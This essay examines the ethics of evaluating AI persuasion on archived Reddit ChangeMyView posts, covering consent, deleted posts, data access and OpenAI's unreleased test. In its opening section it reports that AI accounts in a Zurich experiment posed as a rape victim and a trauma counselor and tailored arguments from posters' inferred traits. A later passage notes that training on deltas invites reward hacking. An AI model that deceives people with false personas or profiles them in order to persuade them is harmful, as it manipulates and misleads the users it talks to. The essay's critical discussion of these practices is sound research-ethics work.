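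Most of the moderators' complaints concern things that an archival evaluation can't do to anyone. The Zurich accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor, and used personal traits inferred from posters' histories to argue with them. The moderators called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, worried about lasting damage and asked, in a post that Retraction Watch quotes, whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

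A university ethics commission approved the Zurich experiment, though the moderators say the researchers later switched from the approved "values based arguments" to personalized ones without consulting the commission. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised to coordinate with communities before future experiments. The moderators also wanted the results left unpublished to discourage similar experiments. The university replied that the risks were minimal and that the findings were too important to suppress.

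The moderators' comparison is stronger on ethics than on science, because archived data couldn't have answered the Zurich question. But an experiment with volunteers could have come closer, so the researchers had a better option than deceiving people.

The moderators' praise for OpenAI is also limited, because they were comparing its test with something they considered a violation. One of them told Retraction Watch that the moderator team was "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who ask first, and objected to manipulating members "rather than simply observing data". An archival evaluation is acceptable by that standard. But the moderators can speak only for the forum and can't consent for the people who wrote the posts.

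### What the authors never agreed to

Someone who posted on ChangeMyView in 2014 invited other users to argue with them, but didn't agree to let a company test its chatbot on their reasons or pay strangers to grade its arguments. The people who replied didn't agree to have their comments used as the human baseline either.

Ethics rules generally allow researchers to study archived public posts without asking for consent. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts about managing time with ADHD, explains that analyzing such posts without contacting anyone or collecting usernames falls outside the US federal definition of research on human subjects. According to *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), current guidelines for social media research accept waiving consent if researchers protect users' anonymity, and asking hundreds or thousands of people after the fact is often infeasible.

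That argument is convincing for a corpus with tens of thousands of participants, but an evaluation may use far fewer. Dönmez and Falenska had crowdworkers judge replies to 100 posts, and a researcher could message 100 posters in an afternoon. Many would never answer, and those who agreed might differ from the rest. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers' use of AI companions, gives another reason not to ask. Researchers would have had to contact people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures, though this is less of a concern for posts on everyday topics such as restaurant tips.

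Reddit users seem to want researchers to ask permission to use their data. Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak surveyed 403 American Reddit users in September 2020 for *When research is the context*. Each user rated, from 0 to 100, how concerning and how appropriate they found 35 short scenarios in which someone collected their data. The scenarios differed in who collected the data, what they collected, why, and what they told users. Consent made the most difference to the ratings. The table shows how the other ways of treating users compared with telling them after the study.

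| What the researchers do | Change in concern | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for consent before the study | −5.5 points | +6.0 points |
| Never tell users | +4.5 points | −5.0 points |

These differences are modest, and Reddit users were less concerned overall than users of Instagram or dating apps. They rated data collection by technology companies about as appropriate as collection by advertisers, and collection by psychology researchers somewhat more appropriate. None of the scenarios involved testing a chatbot's persuasiveness, and the survey was done two years before ChatGPT's release, so people today could feel quite differently about an archival evaluation.

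The respondents were also more concerned about the collection of someone's full comment history than about the use of posts from throwaway accounts, which people often open to discuss something sensitive. The Webis corpus includes forum members' posting histories, which an evaluator could use to guess a poster's age or politics and have a model tailor its reply. The moderators objected to this kind of tailoring, among other things, in the Zurich experiment. The poster would never read the reply, but the evaluator would still have profiled them.

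Individual consent doesn't cover harm to the forum as a whole. In *Beyond the Individual*, Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) point out that the principles behind US research ethics were designed to protect individual subjects, not to address effects on online communities. They held nine workshops with four communities, including the Reddit forum r/AskHistorians. Participants judged research largely by whether it helped or hindered their community's goals, and the team recommends that researchers give something back to the communities they study.

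By that standard, an archival evaluation does ChangeMyView little harm or good. A developer with thousands of AI replies to the forum's posts could help the forum more by teaching its moderators to recognize such replies.

### Personal stories and deleted posts

Petruzzellis and colleagues thought it would be difficult to identify the people in their study of opinion change, because Reddit users write under pseudonyms and the posts gave views on broad topics. This is plausible for someone complaining about speed limits, but less so for someone who explains their view of custody law by describing their own divorce. The forum's rules also require posters to give their reasons at length.

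A pseudonym also offers little protection when a paper quotes a post word for word, since anyone can search for the sentence. The *r/ADHD* study paraphrased every excerpt and checked that searching for the paraphrase didn't lead to the original. Evaluators can do this in their papers, but paraphrasing the test posts is harder. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (2021) notes that exact wording can change a language model's predictions, so a model replying to a paraphrased post would be taking a slightly different test. Removing names and places, as Arnaudo and colleagues did, changes less of the text but may leave a recognizable story.

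The archive may also preserve opinions that people no longer hold. Gilbert and colleagues observe that old posts may not reflect how users present themselves now, and on ChangeMyView a delta often marks when a post went out of date. A test set may include someone's 2014 defense of unpaid internships even though they changed their mind that evening.

People can delete their posts from Reddit but not from copies that researchers have already made. The winning arguments corpus would still contain posts that people deleted after Tan and colleagues collected them. Deletion is common on the forum. More than half of the posts that the Zurich accounts answered were gone by the time the team analyzed its results, though moderators may have removed some of them.

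The *r/ADHD* team confirmed that each post it paraphrased was still public at the time of writing. An evaluator could do the same for every post in a test set before each round of testing. The set would shrink over time, and the remaining posts might be easier or harder than the ones that disappeared, so scores from different years wouldn't be directly comparable. Rescoring older models on the surviving posts would solve much of that problem, and the extra work seems worthwhile to respect people's decisions to delete their posts.

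### Who can get the data

Anyone can download the winning arguments corpus, but newer threads are harder to obtain. *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (Bruns, 2025) summarizes a conference talk by Ari Stillman, who said Reddit shared its data quite openly until it restricted its API, the interface programs use to download posts. The change angered users, especially the unpaid moderators. Academic researchers must now apply for access, and Reddit can refuse or revoke it, according to *Large Language Models Perform on Par with Experts Identifying Mental Health Factors* (2024).

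Some researchers rely on unofficial copies instead. The *r/ADHD* team used an archive shared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data. *What Parents Can See* used Arctic Shift, which redistributes Reddit posts without a license. The people who wrote those posts still own them under Reddit's user agreement.

AI companies can buy access to Reddit's content. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) reports that Google agreed in February 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year for it. In May 2024, OpenAI made a deal to display Reddit content and train models on it. Fortune (2024) reported that the companies didn't disclose the price and that Reddit would offer its users new AI tools in return.

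OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch in January 2025 that its ChangeMyView test was unrelated to this deal. If so, it got the threads some other way, and the moderators' "downloaded copy" could be a public corpus or something else. Either way, the posters didn't agree to be part of a test. The deal still matters for interpreting the scores because it allows OpenAI to train its models on the same threads it uses to test them.

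### What an unreleased test costs outsiders

OpenAI also told TechCrunch that it wouldn't release the test, so outsiders can't run it on other companies' models to see whether they would score higher. OpenAI (2025) describes another test, MakeMePay, as open-sourced, so Dementaviciute and colleagues could run it themselves. They found that its ranking had almost no relationship to general ability. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the ChangeMyView test for a similar weakness.

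Outsiders also can't investigate the jump in o1-mini's score because they don't have the posts and replies. With that text, they could collect new grades and see whether the test had changed. They could also find out which human replies had won deltas and whether the raters preferred them to the others, which would be the most direct check on the raters. These checks would have been most useful while persuasion scores could still affect whether OpenAI released a model.

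Parts of the test are worth keeping private because publishing the posts would spread people's writing further, and future models might train on them. *What Parents Can See* withholds its posts and labels because they could help someone profile individual teenagers, but other material from the study is planned for a public archive.

OpenAI could make a similar compromise by publishing the rubric, the rule for ties, the number of posts, and the spread of grades for human and AI replies. These contain nobody's personal story, and publishing them would settle most of the doubts about what the scores mean. OpenAI could still withhold the posts to protect the people who wrote them, and let outside evaluators check the posts and replies under a confidentiality agreement.

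### Deltas as training data

Someone could also use the archive to make models more persuasive. Each matched pair contains two responses to the same text and a record of which did better, the same form as the human preference data developers use to train chatbots. Dönmez and Falenska warn that developers could use their findings to train models to persuade "specific target groups for harmful purposes". They advise against this and call for work on detecting and preventing manipulative uses of models. Petruzzellis and colleagues caution that knowing when people change their opinions could help someone spread disinformation.

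The Zurich team has already trained a model on comments that won deltas, though not to spread propaganda. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, the trained version earned deltas only about half as often as the generic one, so copying successful comments may not make a capable model more persuasive. But the trained version still did much better than human commenters and could be useful to a propagandist.

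Using deltas as a reward might work better than training a model to imitate the comments that won them, but it would invite reward hacking. The archive is also a poor source of training data and a poor test because it doesn't record how anyone responded to AI text. Even with such records from live conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues barely improved the most advanced commercial models.

Withholding the archived deltas now would do little good, because the corpus has been public since 2016. Developers and researchers can still be careful with data that isn't public yet, especially records of which AI messages changed which people's minds. Live experiments produce those records, so the studies that best measure AI persuasion may also produce the most useful data for making AI more persuasive.
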